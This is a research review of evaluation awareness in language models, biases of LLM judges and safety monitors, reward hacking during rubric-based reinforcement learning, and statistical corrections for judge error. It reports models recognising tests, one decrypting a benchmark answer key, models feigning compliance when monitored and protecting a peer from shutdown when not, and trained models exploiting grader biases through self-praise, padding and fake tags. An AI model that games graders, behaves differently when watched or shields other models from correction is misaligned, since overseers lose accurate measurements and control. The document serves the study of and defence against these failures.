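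In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) showed models two transcripts, one from a simulated safety audit and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the audit 10% of the time, Gemini 3.5 Flash 14%, Claude Opus 4.8 2% and GPT-5.5 1%. The researchers treat unprompted remarks about being tested as a lower bound on awareness and this comparison as closer to an upper bound. The question tells the model that one transcript is a test, which it might not have considered otherwise.

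Donnelly and colleagues wanted to detect when a model recognises an evaluation but doesn't say so. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its reply whenever it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning it in words. The symbol appeared in 99.7% of replies to MMLU (a multiple-choice exam), but in only 5.0% of replies to HarmBench and 14.8% of replies to real user conversations. When the system prompt stated that the interaction was an evaluation, the HarmBench figure rose to 94.3%. The training data included benchmark questions, so the symbol may partly indicate that a prompt looks like an exam. Methods that read the model's internal activations could not reliably predict when the symbol would appear.

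The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, Abdelnabi and Salem altered the internal activations of open reasoning models to make them more or less aware of being tested. This changed how the models handled harmful requests, but the effect varied by model. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when awareness was removed and decreased when it was added. He also describes models that reason during training about what their grader will reward.

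Other results point to smaller effects. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff in which adding statements of evaluation awareness to a model's reasoning had little effect on its answers. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models, but the effects on its behaviour have so far been modest. However, the same review describes much larger effects in two of 1,266 hard web-search problems, where Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answer key.

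Studies may disagree partly because they measure different things. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six measures of evaluation awareness in open models and found that the results barely correlated. A model can tell test transcripts from real ones when asked and still behave the same in both settings.

### What this means for evaluators

The closest test of how evaluators react to monitoring and consequences for themselves is a variant of the peer-scoring scenario. One prompt tells the evaluator that people will review its decisions and that evaluators which break company policy will be retrained or replaced. The other tells it that nobody is monitoring the process. According to *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, models sometimes pretended to comply when they expected monitoring and protected the peer when they did not.

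This shows that an evaluator can respond to a statement about oversight. It is weaker evidence that one responds to subtle signs of a test, because the prompts state openly whether anyone is watching. The monitored version also includes a threat to the evaluator itself, so observation and threat change together. The main measure is whether the evaluator carried out the shutdown, not whether it changed the score.

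The claim that judges and monitors behave better during validation because they recognise it is therefore an inference from research on other tasks. It is a reasonable concern, and a short calculation shows when it would matter. Suppose a monitor believes it faces a test on a share q of the dangerous actions in its validation set and on a share r of those in real use. It catches a share h of dangerous actions when it believes this and a share l when it does not. If the actions are otherwise equally hard to detect, then

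catch rate in validation − catch rate in use = (q − r)(h − l)

Suppose a monitor suspects a test in 45% of dangerous cases during validation and 15% in use, and catches 95% of dangerous actions when it suspects a test and 85% when it does not. It then catches 89.5% of them in validation and 86.5% in use, a gap of 3 percentage points. If it caught only 45% when it did not suspect a test, the gap would be 15 points. A monitor that recognises every test has no gap if its catch rate is the same whether or not it suspects one.

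The format of the validation set could affect q. If exam questions are as conspicuous to judges as they were to the model that Donnelly and colleagues trained, a judge is more likely to recognise a validation set built from them than one built from ordinary work. For monitors, r may also be high, which would narrow the gap. A real attempt to delete a company's database looks much like a test of whether the monitor would stop it.

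A monitor could also conclude that the agent it watches is being tested, even if it doesn't suspect that it is being tested itself. It might then excuse a dangerous command because no real server seems to be at risk. That would be a mistake if the server were real, so it matters how reliably evaluators can tell real transcripts from artificial ones.

### Judging whether a transcript is real

Menon tested this directly in March and April 2026, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 as judges. Each judge was shown pairs drawn from ten artificial transcripts and ten from real users, and ranked the two in each pair by realism. In the artificial transcripts, a coding agent learns either that a new model will replace it or that software is monitoring its actions. Every pair appeared three times in each order.

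Both judges were more likely to pick an artificial transcript as the more realistic of a pair when it came second than when it came first. The second position raised its win rate by 30 to 43 percentage points with Sonnet 4.5, depending on the scenario, and by 7 to 9 points with Opus 4.5. In one pair, Sonnet wrote that a transcript "reads like a carefully constructed evaluation" when it came first, but described the same transcript as genuine research work when it came second.

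The judges also rated each transcript alone, from 0 for definitely artificial to 10 for definitely real. Every artificial transcript had a lower average rating than every real one, so the artificial transcripts would never have won a paired comparison if the verdicts had followed those averages. In the paired comparisons, with order balanced, they won 28% to 45% of the time with Sonnet and 4.4% to 7% with Opus.

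Part of this gap comes from the method, because each rating is an average of three while each comparison is a single verdict. If a judge picked the wrong transcript by chance in 5% of comparisons, the artificial ones would have a 5% win rate, even if the judge's average ratings separated the two groups perfectly. Chance could therefore explain most of the result for Opus, but it is unlikely to explain why artificial transcripts won at least 28% of Sonnet's comparisons. Seeing a second transcript seems to have made Sonnet less certain about something it could recognise in a single transcript.

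The experiment covers only two models from one company and 20 transcripts, and the transcripts could differ in ways other than being real or artificial. It still matters for interpreting research on evaluation awareness, because Ahlqvist and colleagues measure realism with the same kind of pairwise verdict. In their study, revising each step of an audit to look more natural raised the audits' win rate from 10% to 26% with Sonnet 4.6 and from 2% to 7% with Opus 4.8. Position bias alone would not produce such a rise if the order was handled the same way before and after. But the 26% figure depends on the layout of the question, so it can't be read as the share of audits that Sonnet would fail to recognise while taking part in them.

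## What happens when a context-sensitive grader supplies the training reward

In nearly all the experiments so far, the answers stayed fixed and only the verdicts changed. In training, the answers change too, because the model adjusts them to whatever its grader rewards. A bias that would make the grader misjudge a few answers in a benchmark can then affect almost every answer the model writes.

### From a rubric to a training step

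Reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, works best when a program can check the result, as with the final number in a maths problem. Medical advice has no such check, so developers write a rubric for each prompt and have a language model apply it. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained models on medical rubrics with about 30 criteria each. For a question about a common elbow injury in small children, one criterion requires the answer to give the age range of 1 to 4 years, and another requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity". The grader marks each criterion k as met (sₖ = 1) or not met (sₖ = 0), and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

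R = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ

Most of the experiments below use a training method called GRPO. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, often 16, and the grader scores them all. The software then compares each answer with its group:

advantage of answer i = (Rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training adjusts the model's weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. The model then writes answers to other prompts, and the cycle repeats for hundreds of steps.

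Subtracting the group mean makes some of a grader's faults harmless. If a grader takes ten points off every answer, the mean also falls by ten points and the advantages stay the same, so a uniform change in strictness between two versions of a judge would do little damage. The effect of a cue outside the answer, such as a note in the grader's prompt, also cancels out if it changes all 16 scores equally. Cues inside the answer, including tone, padding and confident explanations, are the dangerous ones because the model can learn to produce them.

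### Quality, bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a grader's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Unlike noise, bias recurs when another answer has the feature that triggered it. They define reward hacking as a rise in average bias during training while average quality stays flat or falls.

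Choosing the answer with the highest score selects for bias and noise as well as quality. Suppose a developer picks the highest-scoring of 16 answers, where each score is the sum of quality, bias and noise. These vary independently between answers, with normal distributions and standard deviations of 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The standard deviation of the score is √(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) ≈ 1.22. The highest of 16 normal draws is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected score is about 2.16 above average. Each term contributes in proportion to its variance, so quality accounts for 1.44 of this, and bias and noise for 0.36 each. With a perfect grader, the winner's expected quality would be 1.77 above average, so the imperfect grader loses some quality but is still well worth using.

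Each round of training makes the grader's highest-scoring answers more likely. Quality, the grader's bias toward certain features of the text, and noise can all raise a score. The next group of answers has more of the quality and the favored features, but the noise doesn't carry over because it doesn't depend on the text.

Differences in quality usually shrink before differences in bias do. A small model can learn only so much medicine from a few thousand prompts, and after a while its answers to a question are about equally good. Suppose the standard deviation of quality within a group has shrunk to 0.1, with the other terms unchanged. The best-scored of 16 answers now gains only 0.02 in quality but 0.62 in bias, up from 0.36 at the start. The grader has not become any worse, but the differences in score now come mostly from bias and noise. GRPO makes this worse because it divides by the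 standard deviation of the scores, which turns even small differences into full-sized updates.

Quality can also fall, if the features that earn the bias crowd out useful content. Let σ_q and σ_b be the standard deviations of quality and bias, and ρ the correlation between them. The top-scored answer is then worse than average whenever

σ_q + ρσ_b < 0

With the original values of 1 and 0.5 this can't happen, because ρ is never below −1. But if σ_q has shrunk to 0.3 and ρ is −0.8, the sum is −0.1, and each further step makes the answers slightly worse while their scores keep rising. Yang and colleagues credit Gao, Schulman and Hilton with measuring, in 2023, such a rise and fall for reward models trained to predict people's preferences.

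### A weak grader and a stronger panel

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) looked for the same pattern with ordinary graders. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,800 science prompts. For each subject, GPT-4o-mini was the grader in one run and gpt-oss-120b in another. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also graded the answers, but its grades were never used as reward. On answers from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while gpt-oss-120b agreed with it on 92% of both.

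Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training grader had newly credited and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

This measure could rise without hacking, because the grader's chance errors make up a larger share of the new credits when real progress slows. The scores are better evidence of hacking, since GPT-4o-mini's kept climbing while the panel's levelled off. On HealthBench, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with gpt-oss-120b was still improving at the end, when it reached 0.316.

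The two graders made the same kinds of mistake, though GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. In 36% of the mistakes, the grader gave credit for a multi-part criterion when the answer met only some of the parts. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer did not state, and in 29%, it accepted a related idea or topic instead of the exact claim. These proportions hardly changed during training.

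The rubrics had a problem that replacing the grader did not solve. The panel preferred the model trained with gpt-oss-120b to the untrained model on 85.8% of prompts when it applied the medical rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it compared the same answers without a rubric. On seven-point scales, completeness had risen by 1.07, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight is for including something in the answer, and only 9% is for being correct or leaving something out. The model had learned to add material, which these rubrics would reward even if the grader made no errors.

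Some of the 78.4% may reflect the panel's preferences, since judges from 2026 tend to mark down padded answers. But the trained model's answers also contained more false claims, so those preferences probably don't explain the whole figure.

A panel of three leading models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the trained model itself. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compare how probable it finds those answers with and without the rubric. The gap narrows as the model learns to write that way without the rubric. In all four runs, the gap tracked the panel's score closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The training grader's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so a developer watching only that score would have had no reason to stop earlier.

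### Biases planted on purpose

With an ordinary grader, nobody knows exactly which biases are present or when the model being trained starts to exploit them. Wang and colleagues avoided this by adding a known bias. They trained Qwen3-4B with Qwen3.5-27B as the grader. A second copy of the grader added 0.5 to the score of any answer that had one chosen feature. The features were certain words, a blessing or similar warm phrase, a fixed format, and praise for the answer itself. The researchers tested each feature on instruction-following tasks and medical questions.

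Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. The researchers mark its start as the step when both the average bonus and the share of top-scoring answers with the feature had passed set thresholds. The last column shows the trained model's score on a benchmark of the same kind of task.

| Training data | Rewarded feature | Hacking began at step | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | No training | – | 31.7 |
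| Instructions | None | – | 33.3 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 23.7 |
| Medical | No training | – | 42.8 |
| Medical | None | – | 47.4 |
| Medical | Warm phrases | 68 | 43.2 |
| Medical | Certain words | 91 | 44.4 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 460 | 36.1 |

Self-praise took longest to appear and did the most damage on both datasets. In the first 60 steps, answers that praised themselves had about half the odds of succeeding at their task, so early training discouraged self-praise along with the poor answers it came with. When bias and quality are negatively linked like this, further training also lowers quality, though two runs are weak evidence for a general rule.

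The damage doesn't show up on every benchmark. On Arena-Hard, the model that learned self-praise from instruction tasks scored 10.5, while the model trained without a planted bias scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's pairwise judge favors some of the same features that the training rewarded.

They also built an agent that looks for the start of hacking in training logs. It sees the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the bonus. It compares early answers with late ones and runs its own statistics, and its estimates were within 20 steps of the reference date on average. A simpler monitor, which read three examples and their reasoning at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, raised no alarm in three of the six runs. A single answer that ends with a kind word looks normal, and the problem is visible only when nearly all answers end that way. Every run in this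 comparison contained hacking, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

### Changing the rubric at every step

The most direct remedy is a better grader, but it can be expensive. Yang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the training grader and checked the results with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet costs at least 20 times as much per token, which is affordable for a test every 20 steps but not for grading every training answer. In their medical run with Qwen3-8B, the model's score under Sonnet peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score under GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%.

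Rubric dropout, their remedy that needs less compute, removes a random part of each rubric at every step. The grader scores all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stay comparable. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion then earns a reward only on the steps that include that criterion, while an answer that is better in many ways still scores well. The table shows the scores Sonnet gave the 8B model on questions outside the training set.

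| | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| No dropout, best score at any step | 31.2% | 67.5% |
| No dropout, average over steps 400 to 600 | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| 30% of criteria dropped, same steps | 29.2% | 56.8% |
| 50% of criteria dropped, same steps | 30.1% | 57.4% |

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. Stopping the ordinary science run at its best point would have given a score 10 points higher than continued training with dropout. Picking the best of 30 noisy measurements inflates that score slightly, but not by 10 points. Finding the best point requires a stronger judge or a signal such as the one Mahmoud and colleagues propose, so dropout is most useful to a developer who has neither.

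The method needs no extra calls to the grader, and the models scored about as well as before on the full training rubrics. The main drawback is the risk of dropping too much. With 60% dropout, the late medical score was 27.7%, slightly below the score without dropout.

The medical gains are also uncertain, because nearly every figure comes from a single run. Yang and colleagues twice trained the 4B model on medical rubrics with 50% dropout. One run reached a late score of 26.2% and the other 23.1%, while the run without dropout reached 23.2%. The first run's 3-point gain, the largest medical gain in the study, did not appear in the second. The 7-point gain on science is harder to attribute to chance, but nobody has repeated that run.

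Rubrics often state one requirement several times in different words. If three criteria reward the same thing, dropping each with 50% probability removes all three only 12.5% of the time. A variant called block dropout groups similarly worded criteria and drops each group together, which adds one sorting step before training. For the 8B model, it raised the late score by a further 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science, but these gains are smaller than the difference between the two identical runs.

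### Avoiding steep rewards

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, leave the grader and its criteria alone and change how the model learns. The usual safeguard is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model moves away from its starting version. It limits hacking but also limits learning. Gradient regularisation instead maximises

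average reward − γ‖∇ average reward‖²

The gradient ∇ measures how steeply the reward changes when the model's weights change slightly, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The idea is that true quality changes gradually, whereas a grader's mistakes often form narrow peaks, where a few odd symbols sharply raise the score. The mathematical argument assumes continuous outputs, but text is discrete, so the support for the method comes from experiments.

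In one experiment, researchers trained two small Qwen2.5 models on grade-school maths. The grader, another small model called Qwen2.5-1.5B, could see the correct solution and scored each answer from 1 to 5. For comparison, the researchers trained the models with a program that checks the final answer and its format. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved.

| | 0.5B, model as grader | 1.5B, model as grader | 0.5B, program | 1.5B, program |
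|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No safeguard | 20.7 | 1.9 | 52.1 | 72.9 |
| KL penalty | 24.2 | 55.5 | 44.2 | 72.4 |
| Gradient regularisation | 41.0 | 67.8 | 56.2 | 75.7 |

Without a safeguard, training almost destroyed the larger model's ability to solve the problems. Models wrote unnecessary brackets and made-up HTML tags that fooled the grader, much like the failure in the training run that collapsed into empty answers. Gradient regularisation prevented the collapse and worked better than the KL penalty. Grading with the program worked better still, even with no safeguard, so a language-model grader is a poor choice wherever code can check the answer.

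The KL penalty lowered the smaller model's result from 52.1% to 44.2% (third column). Gradient regularisation adds little computing time. On a harder maths dataset, it lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but writing the answers took 7.4 seconds, so the whole step became only about 1% longer. Developers also have to tune the penalty's strength.

Ackermann and colleagues warn that the method could favour rewards that are flat but wrong. If a grader gives slightly more credit for each extra paragraph, its reward has no narrow peak for the method to avoid, so the method might do little against the padding that Mahmoud and colleagues found. Neither the method nor dropout adds a criterion that the rubric lacks. *RubricArmor* (2026) addresses missing criteria by repairing rubrics before training starts, which moves the work to data preparation.

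### Models that mention their grader

The models in these experiments are small and probably found most biases by trial and error. A more capable model might work out what its grader rewards by reasoning about it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) uses the term "reward-seeker" for a model that aims to do what the grader judges favourably instead of what its designers intended. Such a model might try self-praise in the first few steps of training, whereas Qwen3-4B needed more than 450.

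In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports how often the model reasoned in writing about a grader or reward during training. Claude Opus 4.8 searched the transcripts for this reasoning, counting it only if the prompt hadn't mentioned grading. At the start of reinforcement learning, most of the longer coding-agent episodes contained such reasoning. The rate hardly rose during reinforcement learning, so that stage probably didn't create the habit. On matched coding tasks, Claude Opus 5 mentioned graders about as often.

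A model can mention a grader without trying to exploit it. A programmer who wonders what the tests will check may write better code as a result, and Anthropic doesn't think most of the flagged cases involve exploiting the grader. In a large group of coding tasks, the model cheated and was rewarded for it in about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models. But that count covers attempts to get solutions or hidden tests from outside the task, so it would not include an answer whose wording exploits a grader's bias.

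Anthropic is more concerned when awareness of graders appears in training meant to shape a model's values and conduct, because it could undermine oversight. The rate in that training was about 5% by the end. The true rate may be higher, since Anthropic found that the preceding model, Claude Mythos 5, did not always state its reasoning about being graded.

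## How to test an evaluator and correct its scores

A developer who uses a judge for measurement rather than to train a model can change what the judge sees, watch for changes in the judge, or adjust its results afterwards. Removing a cue requires the fewest assumptions, because a judge can't react to text that isn't in its prompt. Adjusting results requires the most, because it assumes that error rates measured on one sample hold for another.

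### Removing cues from the prompt

A judge rarely needs to be told who wrote an answer, what will happen to the model that wrote it, or how the judge rated earlier items. The developer can leave all of this out and start a new conversation for each item. The judge may still recognise the writing style, though, and leaving out context can remove useful evidence, such as a competent reviewer's note.

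Scoring each criterion of a rubric in a separate request also helps. When a judge gives several sub-scores in one reply, a good overall impression can raise them all, which is known as the halo effect in research on human examiners. When Sunkavalli had six cheap judges score each of five essay criteria in a separate request, the median correlation between sub-scores, after controlling for essay quality, fell from 0.31 to 0.16.

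A judge comparing two answers has to see one of them first, so the usual way to correct for order is to ask twice, with the answers swapped. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this to test judges without human labels, by counting how often a judge's preference between two answers differs between the two orders. Even the best models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases, where one model had written all the answers. Having a judge write its own rubric first reduced inconsistency by 16%. People who took the same test contradicted themselves on up to a third of pairs.

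Many developers average the results from the two orders. This keeps the right winner but distorts the gap, as Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, show with this model of a judge's choice:

log-odds of choosing answer i over answer j = sᵢ − sⱼ ± b

Here s is the judge's underlying score for an answer and b is its preference for the first position, added when i comes first and subtracted when it comes second. Suppose i's score is 1 higher than the other answer's and b is 2. The judge picks i 95% of the time when it comes first and 27% when it comes second. The average is 61%, which corresponds to a gap of 0.45 instead of 1. A true gap of 2 would shrink to 1.05, not 0.90, so the averaged gaps don't add up. Estimating b and the scores together avoids this distortion. This is possible if the comparisons link all the answers and at least one pair appears in both orders.

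### Pinned versions and anchor items

These methods don't help if the judge changes. The developer should request a fixed model version where the provider offers one, and regularly rescore a set of anchor items that people have already rated for quality. In Sunkavalli's data, scoring the same 20 essays before and after a version change would detect four of the five changes at least 86% of the time, with a false alarm in about 5% of checks. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points out of 1,000, required about 100 essays.

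Anchors can also correct the scores. Subtracting each judge's average error on 100 human-scored essays reduced the typical error on other essays from 191 points to 160, and using only ten anchors reduced it to 167. Most of the error remained because the judges also disagreed with people about which essays were better. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays before the correction. Afterward it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so about a quarter of its decisions were still wrong.

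### Correcting a rate for known errors

Suppose a monitor flags 20% of an agent's actions as harmful. The true share depends on the monitor's sensitivity, which is the share of harmful actions it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of harmless actions it leaves alone. Flags come from both kinds of action:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

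true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the corrected rate is 0.15 / 0.85, or 17.6%. The correction adjusts only the rate and doesn't identify which flags are wrong. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the formula to a 1978 method for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test.

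The error rates come from a calibration sample that people have labelled, so they are uncertain too. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include this uncertainty in the variance of the corrected rate:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate among n actions, θ is the corrected rate, q₁ is the sensitivity and q₀ is the specificity. The calibration sample contains m₁ harmful and m₀ harmless actions. If the monitor in the example has checked 2,000 actions and people have labelled 100 harmful and 100 harmless ones, the estimate is 17.6% plus or minus 4.8 points. Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, because most actions are harmless. Labelling 150 harmless and 50 harmful actions instead would therefore narrow the margin to 4.3 points.

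Having people label 200 random actions instead, and ignoring the monitor, would give a margin of 5.3 points. The monitor therefore adds little precision here, and a weaker one would add none. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two chatbots' answers, none of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested would have improved on using the human labels directly, even with unlimited verdicts. By their formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to be at least 85% to do this, and higher if the true rate is far from 50%.

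The correction remains valid if harmful actions become more or less common, but not if the error rates change. Suppose the sensitivity falls to 0.80 in use, perhaps because the monitor now rates its own actions instead of a fixed set of other models' actions. The same 20% flag rate now implies a true rate of 0.15 / 0.75 = 20%, but a developer who still uses the old sensitivity would report 17.6%. The developer can detect this mistake only by collecting new labels from current traffic.

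### Error rates that differ between models

Developers often measure a judge's error rates once and use them for every model they compare. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this can reverse the result. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. When Mistral Large judged the answers, Gemma's uncorrected score was 12.7 points lower than Qwen's. Correcting both scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval that excluded zero.

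The judge was far worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect judge. It was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. The correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies any mismatch. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points.

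A method called PPI++ starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

estimate = average human label + λ × (judge's rate on new items − judge's rate on labelled items)

The weight λ approaches 0 for a poor judge, so the estimate then relies mainly on the human labels. On the biology questions, it put Gemma 14.9 points ahead, which overstated its lead. On maths questions, the two models were within 0.3 points of each other and the difference in J could have been due to chance, yet the shared correction reported a gap of 8.9 points, compared with 0.9 for PPI++. A similar J for both models is therefore necessary but not sufficient for sharing error rates safely.

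### Telling length bias from quality

A developer may want to remove one particular bias, such as a taste for long answers, by adding length to a statistical model of the verdicts. A result from July 2026 shows that verdicts alone can't support this. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, use the model

log-odds of choosing answer i over answer j = θᵢ − θⱼ + c(xᵢ − xⱼ) + κ

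where θ is quality, x is 1 for a wordy answer and 0 for a terse one, c is the judge's bias towards wordy answers, and κ is its preference for the first position. Suppose a judge picks a wordy answer over a terse one 73% of the time, after allowing for order, which is a log-odds of 1. The wordy answer may be better by 1, with no bias. The two may be equally good, with a bias of 1. Or the wordy answer may be worse by 1, with a bias of 2. Raising c while lowering the quality of every wordy answer by the same amount never changes a prediction, so more comparisons can't settle the matter. Position bias is easier to isolate because the same answer can appear in either place, whereas it has only one length.

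Statistical software still returns an estimate of c because it adds an assumption, in effect that quality and length are unrelated. If better answers tend to be longer, the correction treats part of their quality as bias and removes it. Xu and colleagues built sets of 30 answers in which length and quality were unrelated. On these sets, the correction raised the share of the five best answers found using Llama-3.1-8B's verdicts from 50% to 82%. On SummEval, a collection of summaries in which longer ones tend to earn higher human scores, it lowered the share of top summaries found from 52% to 43%. In simulations, the correction began to do harm when the correlation between quality and length exceeded a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the set-up.

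The test checks whether a set of verdicts contains any information about the bias, c. It fixes c at one value, refits the quality estimates, records how well the model fits, and repeats this for other values. If the verdicts were informative about c, some values would fit better than others. In all 48 sets of real verdicts, the fit was the same to four decimal places for every value tried, and using 26 times as many comparisons did not change this.

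A better design is for the developer to write the same content in a terse and a wordy version and treat the two as equally good. Quality then cancels out, and the judge's preference between them measures c directly. Under this design, some values of c fitted much better than others, and more comparisons made the estimate more precise. But the extra words must neither add nor remove anything of value, and human readers have to check this.

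Human labels can also show whether to correct the scores of answers that nobody can rewrite. Xu and colleagues apply a correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with a few trusted comparisons at least as well as the raw ranking does. In 6,000 trials where length was a legitimate sign of quality, this rule never applied the correction when it had ten or more trusted comparisons. The trials reused 60 sets of answers, so the true failure rate could be as high as 6%. With 40 trusted comparisons, the rule applied the correction in only 59% of the cases where length was misleading.

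### Adding a few human comparisons

DIAL, from September 2026, uses human comparisons to correct a group of judges together. It first removes each judge's order effect with the model above, which leaves a score from each judge for each answer. It then looks for a few patterns that account for these scores, namely a consensus ranking and the main ways judges depart from it. It needs the human comparisons only to set the weight of each pattern.

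This saves many labels. Ranking 50 answers from human comparisons alone means estimating 49 differences, while using three patterns means estimating only three weights. With n human comparisons, the expected error (the extra prediction loss per comparison) is about 49/(2n) without the judges and 3/(2n) + Δ with them, where Δ is the error that remains because the patterns can't fully express what people prefer. With 100 comparisons, the error is about 0.245 without the judges and 0.015 + Δ with them. With 10,000, the error without the judges falls to about 0.002, so even a small Δ makes the error larger with the judges than without them. DIAL therefore tests different blends on held-out human choices, and gives the judges less weight if they predict those choices badly.

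Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 judges and report getting rankings close to human ones from few labels. A bias that all the judges share equally is harder to correct because it becomes part of their consensus. If no other pattern separates the bias from quality, the human comparisons can remove it only by shifting the whole estimate away from that consensus.

### Panels of judges

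Shared errors also limit the accuracy of a simple majority vote. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and counted an answer as right if it matched the majority view of 100 people. If the judges' errors had been independent, their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. The actual panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. On two related datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points.

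The number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth depends on φ, the average correlation between two judges' errors:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine judges with a φ of 0.39 are worth about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could not raise this above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Some of these errors may be fair readings of ambiguous sentences, but the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

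Other studies give similar figures. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) estimates that 16 votes in its panels were worth 1.9 to 2.6 independent ones. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found that language-model judges repeated 96% of the most confident errors made by Jev, a typed decision model, compared with the 50% expected if the errors were independent. Asking one judge repeatedly adds even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) took the majority of five votes from Qwen3-1.7B and raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

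A panel can still be worthwhile. The 21 judge configurations in *SynthAVE* (2026) were equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes, yet their combined vote outperformed each individual configuration. Voting also avoids the need for human labels to identify the best single judge. Adding models from different families usually helps more, since errors in that study had a correlation of 0.34 across families and 0.53 within them.

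Voting helps most with biases that differ between judges. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges favoured their own model family in all four families it tested, so a panel drawn mainly from one contestant's family would favour that contestant. Voting can't remove the penalty for invented citations, because all five of the 2026 judges in Lukassen and colleagues' study apply it. For factual claims, *JuryProbe* (2026) sends a panel's riskier approvals to a further check against evidence.

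### An audit plan for one pipeline

Suppose a company wants to know whether customers would prefer a new version of its support chatbot. A judge will compare the old and new versions' answers to 1,000 real questions. The team fixes the judge's model version, prompt, settings and the code that reads the verdict. It removes the chatbots' version names, starts a new conversation for each comparison, and asks in both orders, counting a split verdict as half a win. Then it runs these checks:

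| Check | Sample | Result that rules out use |
|---|---|---|
| Readable verdicts | All calls | More than 1% unreadable |
| Two identical answers | 100 pairs | Judge prefers one copy in 2 or more |
| Sound answer against a copy with a serious planted error | 100 pairs | Fewer than 83 correct |
| Terse and wordy versions that people rate as equal | 100 pairs | Wordy version wins fewer than 40 or more than 60, if the chatbots' answers differ in length |
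| Human preference between the two chatbots | 300 further questions | J below 0.5 |
| Anchor pairs, rescored before each later use | 100 pairs | 9 or more changed verdicts |

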